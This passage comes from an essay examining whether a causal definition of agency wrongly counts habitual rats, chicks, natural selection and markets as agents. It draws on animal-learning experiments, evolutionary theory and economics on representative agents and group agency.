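### Rats that press for food they don't want

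*Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action* (1994), by the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, uses a criterion very close to that of Kenton and colleagues. It counts an action as goal-directed if the action is sensitive both to whether it causes the outcome and to how much the animal currently values that outcome. When a rat presses a lever for food, the first condition concerns the mechanism linking the lever to the food, and the second the mechanism linking the food to the rat's utility.

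In *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, Nelson (2006) explains how experimenters test each one. To test the first, they weaken or reverse the link between pressing and food. On an omission schedule, for example, food arrives if the rat leaves the lever alone, and pressing delays or prevents it. To test the second, they devalue the food, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with lithium chloride, which makes the rat feel sick. They then return the rat to the lever and count its presses without delivering any food, so the rat can't discover at the lever that pressing now leads to something unpleasant. To respond to the devaluation, it has to combine what it learned about the lever with what it learned about the food.

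In 1982 Christopher Adams used this method to compare rats that had made 100 rewarded presses with rats that had made 500. After 100 presses, rats with an aversion to the food pressed less than rats without one, but after 500 the aversion made no difference. The pressing had become a habit, which in this literature means a response that a situation triggers regardless of the current value of its outcome.

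An earlier experiment by Adams, from 1980, shows that rats can keep pressing for food they have gone off. As Nelson describes it, the rats had five days of training, with one session in which every press earned a sucrose pellet and four half-hour sessions in which a pellet became available about once a minute. After the pellets had made them sick, they still pressed as much as untreated rats in the test without food. But when pressing produced pellets again, they pressed less than the untreated rats, so they did have an aversion to the pellets.

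If a habitual rat had many rounds to learn the new rule, as Kenton and colleagues' mouse did, it would get the sickening pellets whenever it pressed and would learn to press less. So the habitual rat passes the test Kenton and colleagues describe and fails only the psychologists' stricter test.

Psychologists made their test stricter because learning from repeated rounds doesn't require a goal. According to Edward Thorndike's 1911 "law of effect", a reward strengthens the connection between a situation and whatever the animal did in it. An animal that learned only this way wouldn't know what pressing the lever leads to, but it would still press less once pressing stopped producing the reward. As Nelson explains, theories of this kind dominated for much of the twentieth century because nobody had an experiment that could distinguish them from theories in which animals expect outcomes. The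 devaluation test without food was one of the first that could.

The adaptation criterion therefore doesn't distinguish a rat that presses a lever because it wants the food from one whose successful responses have just become stronger. Kenton and colleagues seem willing to accept this, since they count a simple learning program that plays a gambling machine as an agent. For anyone who thinks an agent must expect an outcome, false positives are at least as much of a concern here as false negatives.

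### Chicks that chase their food away

In an experiment published in 1986, Wayne Hershberger directly tested the link between action and outcome by making a chick's food bowl move in the same direction as the chick but twice as far. If the chick walked 1 metre towards the bowl, the bowl moved 2 metres away, and the gap grew by 1 metre. The chick could reach the food only by walking away from it, because the bowl then followed and the gap shrank by 1 metre for every metre the chick walked.

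The chicks kept running after the bowl and largely failed to learn to run away from it instead. In this they resemble the thermostat with the reversed heater. Their failure is more serious than the habitual rat's because they could see the bowl retreating whenever they approached it.

The chicks probably could have adapted to other changes. If the food had moved from a red bowl to a blue one, they would presumably have learned to run towards the blue one, and the full test would draw an arrow from the placement of the food to their policy. But if the disconnection check kept both bowls at a fixed distance from a chick however it moved, a chick that chases a retreating bowl would probably go on chasing whichever bowl it associated with food. The arrow would then fail the check, and the full test would treat the chase like the steering of the toy car that turns its wheels towards a lamp.

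This seems a reasonable description of the chase, which may be an inherited routine, but a strange description of the chick. Hershberger's result shows that one response is inflexible, and the same chick might quickly learn a task that didn't involve running towards food.

### Are people's habits like this?

Such habits have been much harder to produce in people. Until 2018 only one published experiment had done so by giving people more practice. In that experiment, published in 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, people who had trained for three days reduced their key-pressing for that snack less than those who had trained for one.

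de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five attempts to produce habits through practice, including two attempts to repeat the 2009 result.

| What people worked for | People | Amounts of training compared | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Experimenters disconnected one wrist |
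| Avoiding a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Experimenters removed one earphone |
| Coins worth points | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal | Some coins began to cost points |
| Snacks (New York) | 64 | about 1,900 or 8,600 presses | People ate one snack until they wanted no more |
| Snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | about 2,100 or 11,400 presses | People ate one snack until they wanted no more |

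All five attempts failed. In the shock experiment, people pressed a foot pedal to protect each wrist. After the experimenters disconnected one wrist, responses to its signal fell by 74% on average, while responses to the other signal fell by 2%. The extra training made no significant difference. In the Amsterdam experiment, people trained for one day cut their pressing for the unwanted snack by 1.1 presses per second, and those trained for three days cut it by 1.65.

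After the shock experiment, De Wit and colleagues also asked people how sure they were that the signal for the disconnected wrist no longer meant a shock. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average answer was 86 in the group with little training and 83 in the group with more. If the group with more training had kept pressing for the disconnected wrist, ignorance would have been a poor explanation.

These results don't rule out habits in people. People in every experiment made some responses for the devalued outcome, especially in the two snack experiments, and a few days may be too short for a habit to form. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which a new habit took an average of 66 days to form, with a range of 18 to 254. They also point out that the people in the 2009 experiment were lying in a noisy brain scanner, and that stress may have made it harder for them to keep their goals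 in mind.

Later experiments have had more success. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023), people played a phone game in their daily lives, and longer training did make them less sensitive to devaluation. The most engaged players were more likely to stay goal-directed, even though they had practiced more and earned more rewards. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) describes a task that produced inflexible responses within about an hour. But the researchers had to exclude about half of the participants in the first version and about 30% in the second, and they hadn't yet compared the task with other ways of producing habits. People therefore do seem to form habits, but these depend on much more than the number of repetitions.

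Much of what we call habit in everyday life isn't habit in this sense, because an action can become automatic while still depending on its outcome. In *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity*, Garr and Delamater trained rats on a sequence of actions for either 20 or 60 days. When they devalued the reward, both groups were equally goal-directed on an overall measure of performance. Similarly, a commuter who drives to work without thinking about the route meets the adaptation criterion if they take another road on hearing that the bridge is closed.

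### No agent, or not acting as one?

In the remaining cases, an animal or a person knows about a change, would prefer a different result, and carries on anyway. Nelson quotes an example from a 1979 diary study by the psychologist James Reason. A man on his way to get his car out passed through his back porch and stopped to put on his boots and gardening jacket, as if to work in the garden.

Kenton and colleagues distinguish a frozen policy from the training process behind it, which suggests one way to classify such cases. A habitual rat contains both. While it presses a lever for food it no longer wants, it is following something like a frozen policy, but over a longer period its own learning revises that policy without a designer. On this view, the rat is an agent over a week of rewarded sessions but not over a few minutes without food, so a tester has to specify the period.

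Nelson's experiments support the view that the habit belongs to a larger adaptive system. Rats formed habits as their rate of pressing became stable. When Nelson changed the reward schedule or the size of the reward, rats with long training became sensitive to the value of the food again. Nelson suggests that habits develop once the relationship between behaviour and reward has become predictable. An animal that considers outcomes only when they are unpredictable saves effort and loses little. It keeps pressing in the devaluation experiment because the food loses its value away from the lever, and nothing at the lever signals the change.

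This makes it sensible to say that the rat is an agent that isn't acting as one at that moment. The adaptation criterion can't express this easily because it classifies whole systems. The full test handles this better because it classifies variables. It can find that pressing the lever isn't a decision in a given model while something else the rat does is one. A person can also act from habit in one place and not in another. De Wit and colleagues describe a field experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more of it there even when it was stale, but the habit made no such difference in a meeting room.

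However, the full test can't connect the habitual action to its agent, because no terminal edge leads to that action. In a model of an evening at the cinema, the choice of film might be a decision, while eating the stale popcorn would be a chance variable like the weather, even though most of us would say that one person did both.

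## Is natural selection an agent by this test?

Natural selection makes an inherited trait more common because the organisms that have it leave more offspring. It produced animals' reflexes and their ability to learn, so the creation-process reply leads back to it whenever a behaviour is innate. It also adapts populations despite having no brain or plan, so it is an obvious candidate for a false positive.

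### Beaks in a drought

To apply the definition, we can treat the mix of traits in a population as the policy and the number of offspring an individual leaves as the utility. The medium ground finches of Daphne Major, a small island in the Galápagos, are a well-measured example. They eat seeds, and birds with deeper beaks can crack larger and harder ones. Hardly any rain fell in 1977, and the finches ate most of the small seeds. Peter Boag and Peter Grant reported in *Intense Natural Selection in a Population of Darwin's Finches* (1981) that the population fell by about 85%. Average beak depth was 9.42 mm before the drought and 9.96 mm among the survivors. Beak depth is strongly heritable in these finches, so the next generation had deeper beaks too.

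Very heavy rain in 1983 then produced a glut of small seeds. Lisle Gibbs and Grant reported in *Oscillating Selection on Darwin's Finches* (1987) that smaller birds now survived better.

The drought changed how a deep beak affected a finch's chance of survival, and deeper beaks, which now helped, became more common. The population therefore meets the adaptation criterion, but no single finch does, at least with respect to its beak. Average beak depth rose because birds with shallow beaks died, not because any bird's beak grew.

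### When beaks stop mattering

For the full test, suppose the model is a chain in which beak depth affects how much a finch eats, which in turn affects how many offspring it leaves. If the tester made the number of offspring independent of food, beak depth would stop adapting to changes in which beaks crack which seeds. Food is therefore only a means, like the mouse's position on the ice. The number of offspring comes last in the chain, so it passes the first condition automatically, as the cheese did.

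In nature the chain continues because offspring carry the policy into the next generation. The diagram can leave out the other generations, just as Kenton and colleagues leave out the gambler's first round.

For the disconnection check, the tester gives every finch the same food whatever its beak. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, writes the change that selection causes in an inherited trait as a product:

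change = (inherited variance in the trait) × (slope of relative fitness on the trait).

Fitness here means reproductive success. If beak depth is no longer related to fitness, the slope is zero and selection on beaks stops. Only drift remains, which is random change because some birds leave more offspring through luck.

Drift can stop the algorithm from finding an agent. Suppose there are 100 finches, half with deep beaks and half with shallow ones, and each chick copies a single parent. If every bird leaves exactly one chick, the mix never changes. If each of the next 100 chicks instead has a randomly chosen parent, the mix typically shifts by about five birds in a generation, and eventually one type takes over. Both rules ignore beaks, but they make different policies probable. The algorithm would treat this difference as a leftover response and remove the edge. The tester can avoid this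 by recording the average mix over many identical populations, which is half and half under both rules. The edge is then terminal, so beak depth is a decision and the number of offspring is a utility.

A more serious problem is that animals inherit many traits together. Finches with deep beaks also tend to be heavy. Suppose the model includes body weight, and the tester has already made food independent of beaks. If the tester now changes the rule for offspring so that heavy birds leave more offspring, beaks will get deeper, and if light birds leave more, beaks will get shallower. Beaks respond even though they no longer do anything, so the edge fails the check. Selection differs in this way from a good designer, who could change one feature and leave a useless one alone. But it also means the verdict depends on whether finches happen to inherit a trait independently of others.

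### Selection can lower the average

Natural selection can lower a population's average reproductive success. Suppose animals meet in random pairs, and each cooperates or defects depending on which behaviour it inherited. Two cooperators leave 3 offspring each, and two defectors leave 1 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the defector leaves 5 and the cooperator leaves none. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like Alice and Bob's choice about whether to confess.

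If a fraction x of the population cooperates, a cooperator leaves 3x offspring on average and a defector leaves 5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x. The defector is ahead by 1 + x, so defectors always spread. The population average is

x(3x) + (1 − x)(1 + 4x) = 1 + 3x − x²,

which is 3 when everyone cooperates and 1 when everyone defects. If 1% of the animals defect at the start, and each type's share of the next generation is proportional to the offspring it leaves, the population changes like this:

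| Generation | Defectors | Average offspring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2.99 |
| 4 | 7% | 2.92 |
| 8 | 42% | 2.40 |
| 10 | 75% | 1.70 |
| 12 | 97% | 1.09 |

Maximizing the share of defectors doesn't work as an alternative goal for selection here, because the outcome depends on who meets whom. If each animal meets its own type 60% of the time and a random partner otherwise, cooperators' average payoff exceeds defectors' by 0.8 − 0.4x, which is always at least 0.4. The same payoffs then take the population to all cooperators and an average payoff of 3.

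Sometimes no feature of the population rises steadily. *The Rock–Paper–Scissors Game and the Evolution of Alternative Male Strategies* (Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively, 1996) describes a Californian lizard whose males come in three types. Orange-throated males take territory from blue-throated ones, blue-throated males guard their mates against yellow-throated ones, and yellow-throated males sneak past orange-throated ones. Whichever type is common, another type has an advantage over it, so the mix cycles about every six years. No score that depends only on the mix can rise throughout the cycle, because the mix returns to where it started. The cycle is also a problem for the full test if the tester waits for the policy to settle, because it may never settle.

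### What Fisher's theorem covers

These cases seem to conflict with the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which Ronald Fisher published in 1930. According to the theorem, the increase in average fitness due to natural selection equals the genetic variance in fitness, which measures how much fitness varies because of inherited differences. Because a variance is never negative, many biologists took the theorem to mean that average fitness can't fall. Gardner recounts that they rejected the theorem decades later, when simple models showed that average fitness can fall.

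But the theorem covers only part of the change. Consider the prisoner's dilemma with random pairs when half the animals cooperate, and treat selection as continuous. Cooperators leave 1.5 offspring and defectors leave 3, so x changes at a rate of 0.5 × 0.5 × (−1.5) = −0.375. *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue* gives a formula that splits the effect on average fitness in two:

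- Cooperators have lower fitness than defectors by 1.5, so replacing them with defectors raises the average at a rate of 0.375 × 1.5 = 0.5625. This is exactly the variance in fitness, as the theorem requires.
- Everyone benefits from having cooperators as partners, so losing them lowers the average at a rate of 0.375 × 3.5 = 1.3125.

Overall, the average falls at a rate of 0.75. Fisher called losses of the second kind deterioration of the environment, and he counted the other animals as part of that environment. Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher’s fundamental theorem of natural selection*, points out that Fisher gave a fuller formula only ten pages after the theorem. In it, average fitness M changes at the rate W − D − M/C, where W is the genetic variance in fitness, D is the deterioration of the environment, and M/C, with C constant, represents the effects of population density.

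Biologists still disagree about how much the theorem matters. According to Grafen, most mathematical population geneticists accept that it is true but doubt that a partial change has any biological significance. Grafen replies that Darwin's argument needs a way to isolate what selection contributes, and that the theorem also identifies the quantity selection improves. Even on Grafen's view, the theorem gives selection only a direction at each moment and doesn't guarantee that the population will end up anywhere good.

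### Whose goal is it?

Samir Okasha's 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* is about "agential thinking" in biology. The University of Bristol's page on the book describes the standard form, in which biologists treat an evolved organism as an agent that pursues survival or reproduction, and its traits as strategies. People also treat natural selection itself as the agent. Veit's *Samir Okasha's Philosophy* (2021) gives the example of "mother nature" choosing the best traits and discarding the worst.

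Okasha is more sympathetic to the first approach, which treats the organism as the agent, because an organism's traits usually work together towards a single end. The two approaches can give different answers in a prisoner's dilemma. Each defector behaves just like an animal trying to have as many offspring as possible. But selection favours defection even though the population would do better if every animal cooperated, so selection doesn't behave like an agent trying to make the population thrive.

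Grafen's formal work also concerns organisms. *A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program* (Grafen 2002) starts from an equation for how gene frequencies change. For each model in a large class, it then constructs a matching problem in which an individual chooses the option that maximises its fitness. Roughly, if every individual has solved its problem, selection has nothing left to change. This supports treating the individual as a maximising agent, with some limits. *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization* finds that individuals in its models maximise something, but it can equate this quantity with fitness only when the effects of traits simply add up.

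The full test can label beak depth a decision and the number of offspring a utility, and assign both to one agent. But it doesn't show whether that agent is the finch, the population or natural selection, so it doesn't settle which approach is right. The finch is the least plausible of the three because it can't choose its beak.

Hamidi and Deacon (2026) state in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that evolution can't bear agency because it isn't directed towards ends. This won't persuade anyone who accepts the adaptation criterion, since it assumes an answer to the question the criterion is supposed to settle. Their account of agency provides a better argument. They think a minimal agent maintains and reproduces itself, so it can succeed or fail at persisting. If the finches on Daphne Major died out, they would have failed in this sense, but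 natural selection wouldn't have.

A more radical objection is that selection isn't a cause at all. *Natural selection according to Darwin* argues that Darwin presented it as a consequence of other processes that people can observe directly. If so, there may be no separate thing called selection that could be an agent. But this doesn't weaken the case against the definition much, because the definition could still wrongly count the population as an agent.

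### Reflexes, ants and a wasp

In the LessWrong discussion of *Discovering Agents*, Ryan Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant decides to fight because it represents a desire to save its queen. Tom Everitt replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution. He said the same of the ant and compared both to the thermostat, which inherits its agency from its designers.

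The comparison has a weakness, because the thermostat's designers are clearly agents but the reflex came from natural selection. Someone who doubts that selection is an agent can accept Everitt's claims about how the reflex would have differed and still conclude that no agent was involved.

The explanation of the ant's behavior also depends on the choice of utility. Most worker ants leave few or no offspring, so their own reproductive success can't explain why they fight. Biologists instead use inclusive fitness, which, as Gardner explains, counts an individual's effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness. A trait that reduces its bearer's reproduction by C and increases a relative's by B spreads if rB is greater than C, where r is their relatedness. A sterile worker has no offspring to lose, so even a small benefit to the queen is enough.

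The standard example of a rigid inherited routine is the digger wasp *Sphex*. The female drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside to inspect the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. In the famous version of the story, an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres away during the inspection. The wasp drags it back and inspects the burrow again, and she does this forty times in a row. The inspection presumably evolved because burrows sometimes collapse or contain intruders, so Everitt could attribute the decision to inspect to evolution rather than the wasp.

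However, Fred Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex Story*, found that the evidence for this endless repetition had always been mixed. The story goes back to the naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who also reported that wasps from another colony pulled the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions. Later experiments, the last published in 1985, were inconclusive too, but Dennett and others made the simple version famous. A wasp that drops the inspection after a few repetitions has adapted within her own lifetime, so we don't need to credit that change to evolution.

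### Is selection only slow?

Natural selection responds to a drought only once the drought has affected which birds survive and breed. MacDermott and colleagues treat this as a difference of degree. People can put on coats as soon as they feel cold, whereas a species needs many generations to evolve thicker fur. They borrow Dennett's term "Darwinian" for agents that adapt by evolution rather than by experience, planning or learning from others.

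Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, calculate how slow selection can be. In their model, the environment changes when a fraction q of the population already has the behaviour that suits the new conditions. When q is small, the expected time to adapt is roughly log(1/q)/Δ generations, where Δ is the growth advantage of the better behaviour. For example, if the best mix of two actions shifts from 50:50 to 80:20, Δ is about 0.19, and making the better behaviour a thousand times rarer adds about 36 generations. If individuals can learn and pass on what they have learned, the delay stays below a fixed limit however rare the better behaviour was.

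If q is zero, the population in this model never adapts, because the model has no mutation and selection can't spread a behaviour that no member has. Mutation can supply new behaviours, but selection still can't favour a change that is harmful now because it would lead to a benefit later. In a giraffe, a nerve to the voice box runs from the brain down the neck, loops around an artery near the heart and comes back up, a detour of several metres. An engineer could redesign the whole route at once, but selection can change it only through intermediate steps that each work well enough.

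But blindness can't disqualify selection under Kenton and colleagues' definition without also disqualifying simple learners, which they count as agents. Suppose a gambler chooses machine A with probability x and machine B otherwise. After each round, the gambler raises the probability of the machine just played, closing a fraction of the gap to 1 equal to the payout (on a scale from 0 to 1). If the average payouts are a and b, playing A raises x by a(1 − x) on average, and playing B lowers it by bx. The expected change in x is

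x × a(1 − x) − (1 − x) × bx = x(1 − x)(a − b).

The same equation describes selection in a population where a fraction x has trait A and the two traits have average fitness a and b. In *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics* (1997), Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin proved that a learner of this kind follows the equation more and more closely as its steps get smaller.

Foresight does not distinguish the gambler from natural selection, so anyone who counts only the gambler as an agent needs another difference. The most plausible one is that the gambler is a single thing that stores what it has learned and gets the payouts itself. Natural selection works through many separate animals, and what helps one may harm the rest. Neither the adaptation criterion nor the full test requires this kind of unity. If agency does require it, natural selection is a false positive for the criterion,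 and also for the full test in the simple models where selection passes it.

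## Is a market an agent by this test?

Natural selection works through animals that don't know they are taking part in it. A market also works through many separate members, but these are people and firms, which almost everyone counts as agents. It is less clear whether the market is a further agent with its own goal.

Suppose that when a loaf costs p dollars, the customers in a town want to buy 120 − 20p loaves a day and the bakers want to sell 40p. At $2 both numbers are 80, so the bakers sell every loaf they offer. If better ovens lead the bakers to offer 100p loaves instead, the numbers match at $1, where both are 100. A new tax or a shift in taste from bread to rice would also change the price. If we treat the price as the market's action, its effects include how customers and bakers respond to it. The price changes when those responses change, so the market seems to meet the adaptation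 criterion.

### The Lucas critique

Economists often predict the effects of a new policy with equations fitted to past data. Robert Lucas objected in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that such equations summarise decision rules that people chose under the old policy. People choose different rules when the policy changes, so the equations change too. Economists call this objection the Lucas critique.

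One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy machinery. Firms that expect the credit to be permanent want somewhat more machinery, while those that expect it to come and go delay buying until it is available and then buy heavily. Lucas assumed a 14% cost of capital and machines that wear out at 15% a year. If the credit typically lasts one year and then disappears for five, switching it on raises the amount of machinery firms want by about 4.5 times as much as a permanent credit would. An economist who assumed that firms saw every credit as permanent would badly underestimate the effect of a temporary one.

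Lucas added that economists can predict people's responses only if people know what rule the government is following. This condition closely matches the requirement that a system be able to learn of a mechanism intervention. Kenton and colleagues similarly conclude from their own work that statistical methods treating mechanisms as independent may fail on data about societies.

However, Lucas's argument only requires the firms to adapt. Total investment changes because it is the sum of what each firm invests. The critique is therefore good evidence that an economy contains agents, but not that the economy itself is an agent.

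The critique also applies to simulations in which every person follows a fixed rule. Evans, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this in *ADAGE* by training simulated households whose policies take tax rates as an input. A trained household can respond to a new tax rate without retraining, much as the sixteen-entry table responds to a new card. As before, whether its policy has changed depends on whether the tax rate counts as a mechanism or an observation.

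### Testing the price and the division of labour

The full test requires a rule for how the price moves, so suppose it rises by one cent a day for each loaf of shortage and falls by one cent a day for each loaf of surplus. This is the same kind of rule as the room controller's, with the price in place of the heater's power and the shortage in place of the missing warmth.

It fails the disconnection check for the same reason. If the tester holds the shortage at 10 loaves regardless of the price, the price keeps rising by 10 cents every day. If the tester holds a surplus instead, the price falls until it reaches zero.

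It is also unclear who adjusts the price. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, points out that in the standard model of a competitive market, everyone takes prices as given, so the model doesn't specify who changes them.

But the market can pass if we choose different variables. In one such chain, the division of labour between bread and other goods affects how much of each the town produces, which affects how satisfied consumers are. If consumers come to like bread more, employers hire more bakers. Satisfaction comes last in the chain, so it passes the first condition automatically. For the disconnection check, the tester fixes the output of every good regardless of how many people work on it. Employers who know this have no reason to hire anyone, so the division of labour stops responding to tastes (provided employers break ties in a fixed way).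 The full test therefore classifies the division of labour as a decision and consumers' satisfaction as a utility.

This resembles Adam Smith's invisible hand, which guides self-interested people to serve one another, and it is also a plausible false positive. When the full test classified a thermometer as a decision, we could reply that somebody did decide on it. We can't say that about the market, because each employer decided only whom to hire and nobody decided how the town should divide its labour. If the modeller adds each employer's hiring and profit to the graph, the test can identify the employers as the agents instead.

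### A market whose taste changes

If the market is an agent, we should be able to say what it wants. Suppose it has two consumers, who each earn $50. The first always spends 80% of her income on bread, the second always spends 20% of his, and both spend the rest on other goods. If a loaf and a unit of other goods each cost $1, the consumers together buy 40 + 10 = 50 loaves and 50 units of other goods.

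A single consumer with $100 who always spent half of it on bread would buy exactly what the two consumers buy together. This is also true when prices change. If bread rises to $2 a loaf and incomes stay the same, the two consumers still spend a total of $50 on it and get 25 loaves, as the single consumer would.

Now suppose a change in technology makes the first consumer's skills more valuable and the second's less valuable, so that she earns $75 and he earns $25. Prices are still $1. Together they buy 60 + 5 = 65 loaves and 35 units of other goods.

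| | First consumer's income | Second consumer's income | Loaves | Other goods | Share spent on bread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $50 | $50 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| After | $75 | $25 | 65 | 35 | 65% |

The market has adapted, but as if its tastes had changed. It had $100 to spend and faced the same prices both times, so it could have bought either combination each time. A single consumer with fixed tastes would not switch from one to the other, so a definition that required one unchanging utility function would have a reason to exclude this market.

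Neither consumer changed how they spend money. The market's overall rule changed because one consumer came to count for more, just as average beak depth rose among the finches without any bird's beak growing.

A couple with the same tastes and earnings might behave differently. If they pooled their income and always split it equally, each would have $50 to spend before and after the change, and they would still buy 50 loaves. The economist Paul Samuelson showed in 1956 that a household that divides its income to maximise its own welfare acts like a single consumer. According to *Empirical Welfare Economics* (2021), a single representative exists quite generally when an efficient rule for dividing resources determines people's incomes. The bread market has no such rule, so its apparent taste depends on who earns the income.

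### When does a market act like one consumer?

Many economic models replace all the consumers in an economy with one "representative" consumer. As *Beyond the Mean* (2024) explains, W. M. Gorman showed in 1953 that this works regardless of how income is distributed only if every consumer would spend an extra dollar in the same way. In the bread example, the first consumer spends 80 cents of an extra dollar on bread and the second spends 20, so Gorman's condition fails.

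Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024), in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, conclude that Gorman's representative "almost never exists". But if the representative's tastes can depend on the distribution of income, they show that one exists for every distribution, as long as the way each person divides spending between goods doesn't depend on how rich they are. They find it by averaging the logarithm of what it costs each person to reach a given level of satisfaction, weighted by each person's share of total income. In the bread example, the representative spends 50% on bread before the change and 65% after it.

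Other attempts to loosen Gorman's condition have been less successful. In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv find that a representative can have preferences with the same structure as those of the people represented only if people's utility is linear in what they receive, so that a tenth loaf is worth as much as the first.

Takashi Negishi showed in 1960 that, under standard assumptions, a competitive market's equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025) explains that each person's weight is inversely proportional to how much they would gain from a little more consumption. A rich person usually gains less from an extra dollar and so gets a larger weight.

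In the bread example, the weights can be the two incomes. *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare* (2024) describes the general version of this result, in which the market maximises the sum of each person's budget times the logarithm of their utility. When the incomes are equal, the division of 100 units that maximises this sum gives the first consumer 40 loaves and 10 other goods, and the second 10 loaves and 40 other goods. When the weights are 75 and 25, it gives the first 60 and 15, and the second 5 and 20. In both cases, these are exactly the amounts the consumers buy. The market maximises a weighted sum each time, but the weights depend on how income is distributed.

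Could it be that a market of perfectly rational people must at least behave like some rational consumer? Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved in the 1970s that it needn't. They studied excess demand, which is how much more of each good people want to buy than they have to sell, at every set of prices. If everyone is a textbook maximiser, total excess demand has three properties:

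- A small change in prices has a small effect.
- Doubling every price has no effect.
- The total value of what people want to buy equals the total value of what they want to sell.

If there are at least as many people as goods, and no price is too close to zero, any pattern with these three properties is the total excess demand of some group of rational people. Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch showed in 1986 that this remains true even if everyone has the same tastes and nearly the same income. So the fact that all of a market's members are agents is very weak evidence that the market behaves like one.

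These theorems show only what can happen. Kirman describes results by Werner Hildenbrand and Jean-Michel Grandmont in which differences between people make total demand more regular. In one of Grandmont's examples, people's demands are so varied that the total is well behaved even if they don't maximise anything, as long as they stay within their budgets. But this weakens the case for calling the market an agent, because its orderly behaviour can come from averaging over people whose demands vary widely.

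A more realistic model has the same problem as the bread market. *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?* (An, Chang and Kim, 2008) simulated an economy in which people differ, face imperfect capital markets and can't freely adjust their working hours. It found that a single household could reproduce the economy's totals only if it had very strange or unstable preferences. Economists often get the same result when they fit a single-household model to American data.

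Kirman also objects that a representative investor doesn't predict what happens when a policy, such as a limit on buying shares with borrowed money, affects only some people. Economists can construct one representative before the change and another after it, but the two will differ. Kirman also reports an example by Michael Jerison in which the representative prefers one situation while everyone it represents prefers the other. (This can't happen in the bread example while income shares stay fixed, because the logarithm of the representative's utility is then a weighted average of the logarithms of the consumers' utilities.) If we treated Jerison's market as an agent, we would have to say it wanted something worse for all its members.

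The full test can't be applied to some markets, because Kenton and colleagues assume that each intervention leads to a single outcome. *The Economy's Potential* (2022) shows that each set of welfare weights has one equilibrium, but people's initial possessions may be compatible with several. In such an economy, the tester could set every mechanism and still not know which equilibrium's prices to record.

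### How many agents are there in a firm?

The full test groups decisions by the utility they serve, so two traders who each care about their own gains count as two agents, even if they have identical tastes, because each wants the bread for herself. A market that met Gorman's condition perfectly would still consist of separate agents.

The test can give a different result for a firm. Suppose one manager sets the price of a product, another sets the advertising budget, and each receives 1% of the profit. In a model with only these two decisions and the profit, both managers respond to the rule for profit, so the algorithm merges them into one agent, which could be interpreted as the firm. But if the modeller adds a variable for each manager's bonus, profit becomes only a means to the bonuses, and the algorithm finds two agents.

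Agents don't have to cooperate to be merged, either. Two donors who have never met, and who care only about how many children in a certain town get vaccinated, would count as one agent, like the human and robot with a shared utility.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that a condition called sufficient recall might help separate such agents. Roughly, it requires that an agent's policies don't depend on one another in a circle. If the two managers choose at the same time, the best price depends on the advertising policy and the best advertising depends on the pricing policy, so the condition would separate them. But if the advertising manager sees the price first and knows everything the pricing manager knew, there is no circle and they stay merged. The condition would also split a person who made both choices but forgot the first before making the second.

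Another example in the paper shows how a system can have a goal that its parts lack. An actor-critic system is a learning program in which a critic estimates how much reward each action will bring and an actor picks the action with the best estimate. The full test identifies two agents, an actor whose goal is a high estimate and a critic whose goal is accurate estimates. Neither agent's utility is the reward itself. Yet Kenton and colleagues say that the system as a whole is trying to influence the reward, and a model with fewer variables represents it as one agent that does so.

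A firm could work like this if it paid salespeople for sales and accountants for accuracy. So a group may have a goal even if none of its members has it. But a designer combined the two parts of the actor-critic system to get reward. Most markets have no such designer, so attributing a goal to them requires some other reason.

### Could a market be a group agent?

In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set out conditions for a group to be an agent. The group must have states that represent how things are and states that specify how things should be, and it must be able to act on these to make the world match its goals. These conditions are modest enough that List and Pettit count a simple robot that sets fallen cylinders upright as an agent.

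Groups have a special difficulty in meeting them, because combining the views of consistent people can produce an inconsistent result. Suppose the three directors of a bakery agree that they should open a second shop only if demand is growing and they can find staff:

| | Demand is growing | Staff are available | Open the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | yes | yes | yes |
| Director B | yes | no | no |
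| Director C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every director is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for opening the shop while a majority votes against opening it. The board can avoid this inconsistency by voting only on the reasons and letting the decision follow from them. It will then open the shop even though two of the three directors are against it. List and Pettit think that groups with such procedures can have attitudes that don't simply mirror those of their members.

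Firms often meet these conditions. A firm has accounts and forecasts that represent its situation, a budget or plan that sets its goals, and managers who can notice when the two don't match. It may also revise a plan that contradicts itself.

A market meets the conditions less well. It arguably meets the first, since prices reflect what many people know about supplies and needs. But nothing in the bread market specifies how much bread there should be. While a board can correct an inconsistency in its choices, the market has no procedure for detecting an inconsistency such as the switch from 50 loaves to 65, and neither consumer has any reason to care about it.

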